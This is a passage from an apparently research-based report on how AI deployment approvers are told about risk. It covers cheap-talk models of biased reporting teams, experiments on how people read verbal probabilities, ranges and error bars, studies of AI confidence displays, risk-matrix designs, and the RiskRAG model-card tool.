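Uncertainty absorption can happen even when everyone wants the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses communication between people whose interests differ. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the basic version, the message costs nothing to send and the receiver can't check it, which economists call cheap talk. The sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such outcomes exist and gives a correct one.

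In the standard example, the true risk r is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The approver chooses a response y, such as how tightly to restrict the system, and loses (y − r)². The team that reports the risk loses (y − (r − b))², so it wants the approver to act as if the risk were lower by b. Both sides know b, which is the team's bias. Bias need not mean bad faith, since the team may sincerely think the approver is too cautious.

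A team can't credibly report exact figures when it wants the approver to act on a slightly lower figure than the true one. If the approver believed every figure, the team would subtract the difference. The approver would learn to add it back, the team would subtract more, and so on. The team can credibly report broad grades, because reporting one grade too low would change the approver's response by more than the team wants.

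To find the grades, take a risk exactly on the boundary between two of them. The team must be indifferent between the two labels there, or it would move the boundary. The approver, knowing only the grade, responds with its midpoint. The team's preferred response, the boundary minus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. Working this through, each grade has to be 4b wider than the next one up. If the top grade has width w, the widths of N grades add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N grades are possible only if

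2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three grades and 1.2 for four, so the team and the approver can sustain at most three grades.

| Grade | Risks it covers | Approver's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

A team that finds a risk of 0.60 wants a response of 0.55. Reporting "low" would produce a response of 0.27 and reporting "medium" would produce 0.70, so the team reports "medium" because 0.70 is closer to 0.55. At a risk of 0.50, it reports "low" because that produces the response closer to the one it wants. "High" is a precise grade because the team has no reason to use it unless the risk is high, while "low" covers more than half the scale. Reporting this way compresses a wide range of risks into one grade, even without a grid.

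Reports have fewer grades when the bias is larger. The last column below shows the approver's typical error, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap between the approver's response and the risk.

| Bias b | Most grades possible | Width of the lowest grade | Approver's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
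| 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

If every report gives the same grade, the approver learns nothing from the reports. This can also happen with any smaller bias, because staff have no reason to make reports informative if the approver ignores them all.

Better charts do not restore detail that is lost because of a conflict of interest. Suppose an honest team has to use a form with three equal grades. The approver's typical error is 0.10, and a form that asks for the exact figure removes it. If the team has a bias of 0.05, the new form changes nothing. Staff can write any number between 0 and 100, but the approver can't believe more than three distinctions among them. The biased team's own average loss is also about seven times what it would be if it could commit in advance to reporting exact figures.

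### Incentives, evidence and a second sender

The most direct remedy is to reduce the bias, b. Cutting it from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the maximum number of grades from three to seven. A hospital could stop paying the triage team a bonus for launching on time, or judge the team partly on how the model performs a year later. Some bias would probably remain, because people who have spent a year building something usually want to see it used.

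When evidence can be verified, staying silent may not hide a bad result. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of work, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose five teams have error rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and each can either show its test log or stay silent. If nobody showed a log, the approver would assume the average, 6%, so the teams at 2% and 4% would do better to show theirs. The approver would then assume 8% for the silent teams, the average of the remaining three, so the 6% team would show its log, and then the 8% team would too. Only the 10% team has nothing to gain by showing its log, so the approver can infer its error rate from its silence.

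This argument, known as unravelling, works only if the approver knows that the log exists. Suppose half of all teams never ran the test, and their models have the same spread of error rates. A missing result might then mean only that the team never ran the test. The approver would assume an error rate of about 6.9%, and the teams at 8% and 10% could withhold their results without standing out from the untested ones. An approver who has never heard of the rare type of patient is in a worse position, since they wouldn't notice that the figure was missing. Asking for a list of every test that staff planned or ran would help more than asking staff to be honest about the results they chose to include.

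Staff can also respond by not gathering the detail in the first place. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) changes the cheap-talk model so that the sender must spend resources to gather information. The sender then passes on everything learned, which overturns many of the original model's predictions. A team has no reason to gather detail that it would later blur, so it runs a coarser test and reports the result in full. The approver sees an honest report about a risk that nobody measured properly, and an audit comparing the report with the test records would find nothing missing.

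A second team reporting the risk may help even if it has the same bias as the first. Suppose both teams know the true risk, both want it to look lower, and the approver always acts on the higher of their two figures. If one team reports honestly, the other can't pull the figure down and doesn't want to push it up, so neither has a reason to stop being honest. But if both understate the risk by as much as they want to, neither has a reason to change that either, and both prefer this outcome. Two teams that share a manager and a launch date could easily settle on the lower figure.

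A reviewer who gains by finding faults has no reason to help leave them out of a report. If the evidence is verifiable and both the testers and the reviewer have all of it, each finding will favor one side, and that side will disclose it. This is a strategic reason for the independence the Federal Reserve asks of people who provide "effective challenge". The argument is weaker if the reviewer sees only what the testers hand over, or if the reviewer's next promotion depends on the head of the product.

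### A chain of interested managers

The layering calculation assumes that each manager filters information the same way whatever the others do, but managers with interests of their own would anticipate each other. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) models a chain of people leading to a decision maker, such as a chief executive, in which everyone cares about the decision and anyone can conceal some or all of what they receive. To analyze the chain, it is enough to consider outcomes in which only the first person conceals anything. When the choice is between two actions, such as approve or reject, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information gets through, however long the chain is.

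In an invented example with one vice president, 72 of 100 candidate systems are safe and 28 are unsafe. The chief executive approves a system if the chance that it is unsafe is at most 20%, and the development team wants every system approved. The team picks a test that passes all the safe systems and catches only 10 of the unsafe ones. Of the 90 systems that pass, 18 are unsafe, which is exactly 20%. The chief executive knows how weak the test is and approves all 90 anyway, although on average this is no better than rejecting them.

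If a vice president who tolerates only a 10% chance that a system is unsafe stands between the team and the chief executive, the vice president would withhold a passing result from the weak test. Without that result, the chief executive would reject the system. The team therefore has to choose a test that catches 20 of the unsafe systems. Then 80 systems pass, of which 8 are unsafe, and the vice president forwards the results. The chief executive benefits from having a more cautious vice president. Mahzoon likewise concludes that the choice of pivotal vice president affects the payoff of the person at the top.

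This result and the layering calculation lead to different advice. Removing a layer of management helps if staff drop caveats to save effort. If they do it to influence the decision, removing a layer may have no effect, or may do harm if that layer was the cautious vice president. An organisation with both problems would do better to keep the cautious reviewer and let testers send their caveats straight to the approver.

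Intermediaries can also affect how honest the sender is. In some versions of the cheap-talk model, random errors in transmission make both sides better off, roughly because the receiver reacts less sharply to each message and the sender gains less by distorting it. The laboratory evidence that *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) cites is mixed. In one set of results, senders told the truth more often when an intermediary garbled their messages, but the information lost to garbling could outweigh the gain. In a later experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim, mediation led senders with different information to send more distinct messages, and receivers did better. These findings do not justify adding a layer of managers who misread test results.

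### How well the assumptions fit real reporting

Cheap-talk models, in which misreporting carries no direct penalty, poorly describe the reporting of a measured error rate, because validators can rerun the test and an employee who invents a figure may be dismissed. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, notes that people usually communicate through several channels and that misreporting carries a penalty in some of them. Kartik's model therefore adds a channel with such a penalty to the one without. As the penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk, so a token penalty for distorting a figure may achieve little.

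An approval paper contains both checkable and uncheckable statements. Readers can check "40 errors in 1,000 cases", and a false figure could end a career. Terms like "acceptable", "limited" and "well understood" carry almost no risk for the writer, because nobody can prove them false. The three-grade result probably describes the adjectives better than the numbers, and it applies most strongly to executives who skip the numbers.

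Concern for reputation also discourages teams from understating common errors more than rare ones. The hospital would use the triage model about 3,800 times a week. A true error rate of 4% would produce about 150 errors a week, so if someone counted them, a team that had reported 2% would soon look foolish. A severe failure that happens once in a million uses would appear about once in five years. By then the team lead may have another job, and a single case would not show that the team's estimate of the failure rate was wrong.

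The model also assumes that the sender knows the risk exactly and that the approver knows b. Testers never know the true rate, and an approver can only guess how much a team wants its launch. An approver who guesses too low will be misled in a consistent direction, which can't happen in the model. Researchers have observed staff withholding bad news, but they can't tell from this alone whether the staff wanted a particular decision, feared the boss or wanted to keep the paper short.

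Taken literally, the model implies that the approver would make smaller errors by letting the team decide, at every level of bias in the table above. With a bias of 0.05, the approver's typical error is 0.13, while the team would choose a response 0.05 below the true risk nearly every time. An organisation that wants an approver must think that the team's bias is much larger than that, that the team doesn't know the risk so well, or that someone outside the team should answer for the harm. For rare and severe failures of a learned system, the team plainly doesn't know the risk so well, and asking it for a more candid report can't supply the missing knowledge.

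## Experiments on words, numbers and ranges

An approver can misread even an honestly written approval paper. Psychologists have studied how this happens by giving different groups the same facts in different forms. The studies below mostly recruited members of the public, students, scientists or doctors, and none recruited managers or executives.

### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

A verbal probability is a likelihood stated in words, such as "unlikely". Much of the evidence on how people read such words comes from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. The panel defines each of its seven terms as a range of probabilities. "Very unlikely", for example, means less than 10%.

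Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and used a slider to mark the probability they thought its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the panel's own numerical range beside each probability term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

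| Term | Panel's definition | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the median reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing, even though half of these readers could look up the definitions. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting numbers beside the terms reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's ranges from 53% to 41%, which is still high given that the answer was on the screen.

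A later survey found the same pattern in many countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu's university, Fordham, reports that most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Adding numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms and made readings more alike across languages.

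Instead of adding numbers, an organisation could redefine its terms to match how people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new boundaries from American responses to the survey. About 40% of Australian and British readings fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's ranges. Redefining terms works less well for rare harms, because people use "very unlikely" loosely and its new range has to be wider. An approver can then tell even less from the term about whether a failure happens once in 20 cases or once in 20,000.

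The approver also has to know which event the word describes. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about vaguely defined "extreme" temperatures than in one about a sea level rise of four metres. They advise defining events as precisely as possible. If the paper on the hospital's triage model calls a severe failure "very unlikely", the phrase could refer to one patient or to a whole year. At a rate of one in 100,000, a severe failure is very unlikely for any one patient, but the chance of at least one over 200,000 uses a year is about 86%.

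### Positive and negative wording

Readers came closer to the panel's definition of "very likely" than to its definition of "very unlikely", although the two definitions are symmetrical. When the text gave no numbers, the median reading of "very likely" was 4 percentage points outside the panel's range, while that of "very unlikely" was 23 points outside. A general pull towards the middle of the scale would have affected both terms about equally, so it alone does not explain the difference.

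The wording of the sentences may explain part of the gap. To balance the terms, Budescu and colleagues rewrote some of the panel's sentences in the negative. Participants read, for instance, that it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained such a double negative, and anyone who missed the "not" would have moved the slider to the wrong end.

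Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* observes that the panel mostly uses positively worded terms, and suggests that this may have worked well for it. Approval papers can't easily do the same, because they often need to describe harm that probably won't happen. "Severe failures are very unlikely" is the natural wording, while "The model is very likely to avoid severe failures" is clumsier and sounds more reassuring. Writers can avoid choosing between the two by giving numbers, such as "none in 1,000 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 1,000".

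Numbers can also be framed. "96% accurate" and "8,000 errors a year" describe the same test result. Many experiments have shown that changing the wording of a choice changes what people choose, and Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, point out that researchers have found such effects among motivated experts too. It is unclear how much the framing of an error rate would change a decision to deploy a learned system. Giving both figures adds only one line, so the hospital may as well include both.

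### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Staff may leave out an interval because they fear it will make them look unsure of their work. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) examined this concern in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

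In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the estimate and a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two was small enough to be due to chance.

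Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four online experiments. They report effects as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What readers saw besides the estimate | Change in trust in the number (d) | Change in trust in the source (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (could be zero) |
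| A statement that the figure is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The BBC experiment tested the range in a real news article. Readers who saw that unemployment had risen to "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but their trust in the number and in the statisticians was not detectably lower. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar result with 10,519 people and figures about COVID-19. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

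The verbal statement probably reduced trust more because it set no limits. The range around the unemployment figure extended less than 5% either way, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost anything. It is reasonable to trust a figure less when its uncertainty has no stated limits. For the triage team, "4% (2.9% to 5.4%)" should therefore reduce trust less than "about 4%, although this is uncertain". Softer wording does not solve the problem, because when the text only added "an estimated" before the figure, readers trusted it as much as before but did not notice that it was uncertain.

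In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues made the range half as wide or twice as wide, but this did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. They suspect this was because readers had nothing to compare the range with. The result is less encouraging for an approver, who has to respond to the width because the triage model's range is much wider for the rare type of patient than for patients overall. Printing the ranges achieves little if the approver notices only that both figures have them. A sentence explaining what the wider range means would probably help, though nobody tested one in these experiments.

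People can also react in opposite ways when the average effect is near zero. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older studies of health risks in which between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% as a sign of the opposite. The average matters to a statistics office with millions of readers, but a team that reports to one executive needs to know how that executive reacts.

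### The average and the individual patient

Readers who notice an interval may still misunderstand what it covers. Suppose the hospital group compares waiting times for 7,000 patients sorted by the triage model and 7,000 sorted by nurses. The average wait is 180 minutes with the model and 190 with nurses, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 8 to 12 minutes.

An executive could easily conclude, wrongly, that nearly every patient will wait about 10 minutes less. Individual waits vary far more than the averages do. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, a randomly chosen patient sorted by the model has a shorter wait than a randomly chosen patient from the other group only about 55% of the time. Testing ten times as many patients would narrow the interval to between 9.4 and 10.6 minutes but leave the 55% unchanged, because more testing gives a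 more precise estimate of the average without reducing the spread in individual waits.

Training in statistics does not reliably prevent this confusion. Soyer and Hogarth showed 257 academic economists around the world the results of a regression, a line fitted through data to predict an outcome from another quantity. The results were in the format that economics journals normally use. The survey then asked about individuals, such as how large that quantity had to be for someone to have a 95% chance of a positive outcome. Many economists answered as if the only uncertainty were in the position of the line, and ignored how widely individual cases scatter around it.

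Economists have little practice at looking for that scatter. For *The illusion of predictability* (2012), Soyer and Hogarth also checked 441 articles in four leading journals and found that fewer than 10% of the regression studies reported its size. Adding a graph of the individual data points and a number for the scatter did not help the economists much, but the answers became much more accurate when Soyer and Hogarth removed the statistics and left only the graph.

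*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings in charts that showed the uncertainty in the average, the spread in individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty in the average could greatly overestimate the size of a treatment's effect. Charts that showed both led to more accurate judgements and, on average, little changed participants' other impressions of the findings.

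The two studies seem to disagree on whether adding information helps, probably because people answer from whatever is most prominent. The economists were given a familiar table and may have barely used the graph beside it, whereas Zhang and colleagues put both kinds of uncertainty in one chart. If that explanation is right, adding a good chart to page six of a hospital paper headed "96% accurate" probably won't change many minds.

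The same confusion about the triage model's errors could lead to bad staffing decisions. If an emergency department sees 50 patients a night, the interval of 2.9% to 5.4% corresponds to an average of 1.5 to 2.7 errors a night. A manager who took this as the range for a single night would prepare for three errors at most. Even if the true rate is exactly 4%, about one night in seven would have four or more errors, and about one in eight would have none.

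### Error bars and charts of distributions

Error bars, the usual way to draw uncertainty, make the confusion worse. These lines extend above and below a point or column on a chart. They can show a confidence interval, a standard deviation or several other quantities, and authors often don't label which. In the waiting-time trial, error bars would extend 1.4 minutes either way if they showed the confidence interval for each group's average, and 60 minutes if they showed the standard deviation. *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* (2026) cites a survey in which 31.5% of published researchers misinterpreted error bars.

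People can misread bars that show the spread in individual outcomes. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* describes a test in which 96 people saw the average levels of two chemicals in samples of sea water, with bars that covered 95% of the measurements. They estimated how often a sample would contain more of chemical B than of chemical A. The correct answer was about 75%, but more than half of the viewers guessed about 50 percentage points too low, and most of these answered 20% or 25%. Some of them may have answered the question backwards, since A exceeds B about 25% of the time.

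The paper tested an animated chart as an alternative. Each frame shows one possible outcome, drawn at random from the distribution, so the viewer can see how often B comes out above A. Viewers judged that frequency more accurately from the animation than from error bars or violin plots (shapes that are widest at a distribution's most common values). For the triage model, each frame could show one night's patients, with the misjudged ones in red.

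Animations work less well for severe failures, the harms that matter most, when these are rare. If each frame showed one night with 50 patients and the true rate of severe failures were 0.1%, a viewer would see one in about every 20 frames. At a rate of one in 100,000, they would have to watch about 2,000 frames on average to see one. Animations also can't go into a printed board paper.

Other visual devices have had mixed success. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error* mentions a study in which most teachers were confused by blurred marks and shades of colour used to show uncertainty in test scores. The paper concludes from the wider literature that the best chart depends on the kind of uncertainty and the judgement the reader has to make. *Engaging with uncertainty when engagement is uncertain* (2026) warns that error bars, box plots and similar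 charts assume some statistical training. Advice to give executives "visual summaries" is therefore too general unless it specifies the chart and the decision.

### Showing people an AI system's confidence

Many machine learning systems can attach a probability to each answer. An executive who approves deployment may have to decide whether staff should see that probability, and may also see such figures in an approval paper. In an early experiment by Zukerman and Maruf (2024), reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, 86 online workers imagined living in a retirement village where an AI system predicted each resident's risk of heart disease.

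Participants read a prediction with a short explanation and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept it. They then learned how confident the system was. A confidence of 90% raised the average rating by about half a point. A confidence of 65% lowered it by a quarter of a point in one part of the experiment and by half a point in the other. Zukerman and Maruf infer that the stated confidence may need to be high to make people more willing to accept a prediction.

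Some participants saw the confidence as a frequency, for example "180 (90%) out of 200" similar residents. When people could compare this with the bare percentage, they chose the frequency as the better aid to a decision in 90 of 116 responses and the percentage in only 10. A frequency also conveys some of the strength of the evidence. Both 18 correct predictions out of 20 and 180 out of 200 are 90%, but the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97% for the first and from 85% to 93% for the second.

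Participants who saw only frequencies became more willing to accept predictions based on 200 people and less willing to accept those based on 20. But the experiment used only four scenarios, and the larger group appeared only with a confident prediction of illness or an unconfident prediction of health. Those combinations, rather than the size of the group, could explain the effect. The confidence figures were also invented, so the experiment could measure whether people accepted predictions but not whether they accepted the right ones.

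Researchers at RWTH Aachen University set out to measure how often people make correct decisions in a realistic job. Their plan, published in *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Daling and colleagues, 2025), was to study 150 employed people, including one group that would see no confidence information. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) reports an experiment that differed from this plan. It had 104 participants, 53% of them students, and every participant saw some form of confidence information.

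Participants answered ten customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies ranked by an AI system. They knew its first choice was right 80% of the time. One group saw each reply's probability as a decimal, and the other saw a traffic light. For two emails, the system ranked the correct reply second.

| Score of the wrong first choice and the correct second choice | Traffic lights shown | Correct answers with traffic lights | Correct answers with decimals |
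|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 43 of 51 (84%) | 51 of 53 (96%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow and yellow | 45 of 51 (88%) | 35 of 53 (66%) |

The traffic lights seem to have done harm when the two replies fell on opposite sides of a colour boundary, because the correct reply looked bad. They helped when both replies were yellow, perhaps because people then had to read the replies and think. The boundaries between bands in a risk matrix can mislead in the same way.

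These results are suggestive at best. The decimal group also did better on one email where the system's first choice was correct, and Markus and colleagues can't explain why. They compared the groups on nine emails, and none of the three differences would still be significant after a simple correction for that many comparisons. Every group saw confidence information, so the experiment also can't show whether either display was better than showing none. Earlier studies that Markus and colleagues review had mixed results on that question.

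*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment that was closer to a manager's work. In it, 609 online workers played the manager of a bread shop and decided how many loaves to order each day. Daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for half of the players and between 50 and 950 for the other half. Most players received recommendations from an algorithm, which did not display its confidence. Only 52 of the 609 earned more than the algorithm would have.

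Players who faced the more variable demand followed the algorithm more often (in 48% of rounds, compared with 38%) but ended up trusting it less (3.8, compared with 4.8 on a seven-point scale). This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that measure only trust. An executive who reports less confidence in a triage model after seeing its intervals might still approve it, because nurses would also struggle with the patients it is uncertain about.

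A detailed explanation also did not increase use of the algorithm. Players who learned both why it was designed that way and how it calculated each order followed it in 36% of rounds, compared with 45% for players who received no such explanation. Altintas and colleagues suggest that the explanation made people think they could do the calculation better themselves, although most could not.

### What the results imply for executives

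None of these studies specifically recruited managers or executives. Some of the BBC's readers and the people in the large public samples presumably held such jobs, but the main results do not report them separately. The shop managers in Altintas and colleagues' study were online workers with college degrees playing a role. Any conclusion about executives who approve deployment is therefore an inference from other people's behaviour.

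The inference to executives is strongest where very different groups made the same mistake. People in 25 samples read verbal probabilities as closer to 50% than intended, and Budescu and colleagues found no consistent link between these readings and age, sex or views on climate change. Economists, doctors and data scientists all confused the uncertainty in an average with the spread in individual outcomes, so there is no obvious reason to expect executives without statistical training to avoid that error.

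The results on trust apply less well to executives. Unlike someone reading a news article about the unemployment rate, an approver knows the team, has seen its earlier forecasts succeed or fail, and may answer personally for a bad launch. An approver could therefore welcome an honest range more than the public did, or less if they want a clear yes to repeat to the board. The results on displays of AI confidence are the weakest guide, because they vary by task even among students and online workers.

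Approvers can also ask questions, which almost no participant could. A conversation with a tester might correct a misreading of "very unlikely", but only if the approver suspects one. The experiments suggest that people often don't, because they assume that others use these words as they do. An organisation could easily check for this by having each member of the approving committee write down, before the discussion starts, how many severe failures a year they expect based on the paper in front of them. If the answers range from none to 600, the members do not yet share an understanding of the risk.

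## Experiments on risk matrices and AI risk reports

Researchers who test risk matrices and AI risk reports have mostly measured which format people prefer and how well they understand it. They have rarely measured whether people then make better decisions. Executives may like a new format for an approval paper without understanding it any better, and may still decide badly when they do understand it.

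### New numbers on the axes of a matrix

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested what people understand from a risk matrix, whereas Cox's proofs concern what one can express. They copied the likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register, a public list of threats to the country. The bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%, and each is about five times as likely as the one before. Impact also had five bands, from "limited" to "catastrophic", and participants learned that each was five times worse than the one before.

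In the first trial, 1,426 UK adults judged imaginary flood risks. Some saw an ordinary risk matrix, some saw one with square cells, and some saw one with cells that grew larger towards the top right. A control group read the same information in a sentence or two. Participants then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two flood schemes had reduced a likelihood more.

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
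|---|---|
| Matrix with growing cells | 7.75 |
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Text | 7.21 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |

Someone who guessed every answer would have averaged 5, because six of the questions offered six options and the other twelve offered three. Only the matrix with growing cells led to significantly higher scores than text, by about half a point.

The second trial, with 1,273 other adults, changed the numbers on the scales. Half the participants saw the bands numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The average score was 7.61 with the ordinary numbers and 10.39 with the new ones, by far the largest effect in either trial.

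The new numbers probably helped because they show how unequal the steps are. Suppose one scheme moves flood A from the fifth likelihood band to the fourth, and another moves flood B from the second to the first. Both floods drop by one with the ordinary numbers, but with the new numbers A drops from 625 to 125 and B from 5 to 1, which makes it obvious that A's likelihood fell further. Both groups knew from the instructions that each step meant a factor of five, but people with the ordinary numbers had to keep it in mind. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could almost read the answer off the new numbers. Sutherland and colleagues still found a large gain when they left those questions out.

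The grid mattered much less than the numbers. With the new numbers and a separate key, people who read text scored 10.91 on average, and people who saw a standard matrix scored 10.32. Text did worse, at 9.19, when the definitions were inside the sentence. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?* that a redesigned matrix raised scores from about 7 to 11, but the redesign combined growing cells with the new numbers. When the definitions were on the axes, the full redesign scored 11.05, and a matrix with the new numbers and ordinary cells scored 10.86. The growing cells, which the UK's 2020 National Risk Register adopted, seem to have contributed little to the improvement.

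Over a quarter of the participants in the second trial had used a risk matrix before, and they also did better with the new numbers, averaging 9.92 compared with 7.88. This is encouraging for executives who have seen many ordinary matrices.

None of the formats affected whether participants preferred to reduce a flood's likelihood or its impact. They were asked which one a local government should spend money on lowering by one band. Either choice would divide likelihood times impact by about five, so neither was wrong. Participants chose impact about 55% of the time in the first trial and 54% in the second. A format meant only to inform approvers should arguably not change such priorities.

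People did not favour the format that helped them most: 42% preferred numbers from 1 to 5, and 35% preferred 1 to 625. Those who had worked with the 1 to 625 numbers scored nearly three points higher, but they did not rate their format as easier to understand or feel more confident using it. A company that asked its executives which matrix they liked would probably keep the less effective 1 to 5 version.

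The participants were members of the public who judged one or two abstract flood risks at a time, while an approver may face a grid with dozens of entries and know the history behind some of them. In the questions, each risk's position on the grid was also taken as correct. In the triage example, the staff mainly struggle to place the error rate for the rare type of patient, which could belong in any of four bands. Better numbers on the axis don't help with that and may do harm, since Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that a figure such as 625 can make a rough estimate look precise.

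### Colours in a matrix

Proto and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of colour in two randomised studies. They concluded, as quoted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, that people may prefer to move a risk across a colour boundary even when this is not the better choice. Suppose the hospital can make only one improvement. Moving a minor fault from yellow to green might look like more progress than halving a serious risk that stays yellow.

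Sutherland and Protopopescu report that highly numerate people were the most prone to this effect, and they advise against colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. But the evidence for removing colour is still thin. Proto and colleagues did not find the effect consistently at other levels of impact, and they wanted the results replicated.

One colour can also stand for different risks. The University of Leeds' *Using categories to communicate risk information* (2026) summarises several studies of UK weather warnings. An amber warning can mean that moderate harm is likely or that severe harm is unlikely, and people tended to worry more about the first. Telling them that an event had a low likelihood could reduce both their concern and their trust in the forecast.

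This is awkward for anyone reporting a rare but severe failure of a machine learning system, because leaving out the low likelihood would be misleading. The Leeds researchers recommend adding a concrete instruction. In the hospital's paper, that could be "approve only if a nurse checks every patient before discharge".

### RiskRAG and the people who write to managers

Much of the evidence about a learned system doesn't fit in a risk matrix, and developers often record it in a model card, a short document that states what a model is for, how it was tested and where it fails. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that drafts the risk section of such a card. The tool searches the cards of similar models and a public database of 649 AI incidents. A language model then turns the results into a list of risks, each with examples of affected uses and ways to reduce the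 risk. Risks rank higher if they affect more of the example uses or have already caused harm.

Rao and colleagues designed the report with 16 AI developers over five rounds, revising it after each. In 40-minute sessions, the developers discussed a card they had used themselves, then considered whether they would use a certain language model in a chatbot that helps filter job applicants. They asked for concrete examples of uses, practical remedies, a clearer layout and some indication of which risks mattered most. The five requirements that came out of the sessions did not include estimates of how likely a risk is or how strong the evidence for it is, both of which an approver would need.

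Another 50 developers compared a RiskRAG report with the risk sections of an ordinary model card. Their task was to email their line manager asking for approval to use a model in hiring, and to be candid about its risks. Most of them (74%) chose RiskRAG. On a five-point scale, the developers rated it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks (3.40 for the ordinary card) and 4.08 for offering clear remedies (3.08 for the ordinary card). It also scored higher on ease of understanding and relevance to hiring, but those differences could have been due to chance.

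The setting resembles a real approval, but the study tested only the developers who wrote the emails. All of them were told to ask for approval, so there was no decision to measure. Rao and colleagues reported what the developers thought of the documents, but not how good the emails were or how a manager would have responded.

In the final study, 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for describing photographs on web pages or for writing subtitles. They made a first choice from short descriptions, then read about a past incident and saw either RiskRAG reports or the original risk sections. They could then change their choice. Each person did the task twice, once with each kind of report.

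Most people changed their choice whichever report they read. Among developers, 82% switched after reading RiskRAG and 76% after reading the original card, a difference of about two people. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference of about three people. Rao and colleagues chose pairs of models with no right answer, so a switch was neither an improvement nor a mistake.

Three of the authors scored how well participants explained their choices, counting the risks and remedies in each explanation and rating how well it weighed risks against benefits. Developers and designers gave significantly better explanations with RiskRAG. Media professionals were the most likely to prefer RiskRAG (70%, compared with 63% of designers and 58% of developers), but their explanations did not improve significantly. The scoring may also have favoured RiskRAG, because its reports list remedies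 that participants could repeat.

Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading a report. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG, which Rao and colleagues attribute to more careful thinking, and some participants' comments support this. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and some readers found the report's chart hard to follow at first, which could also have lowered their confidence.

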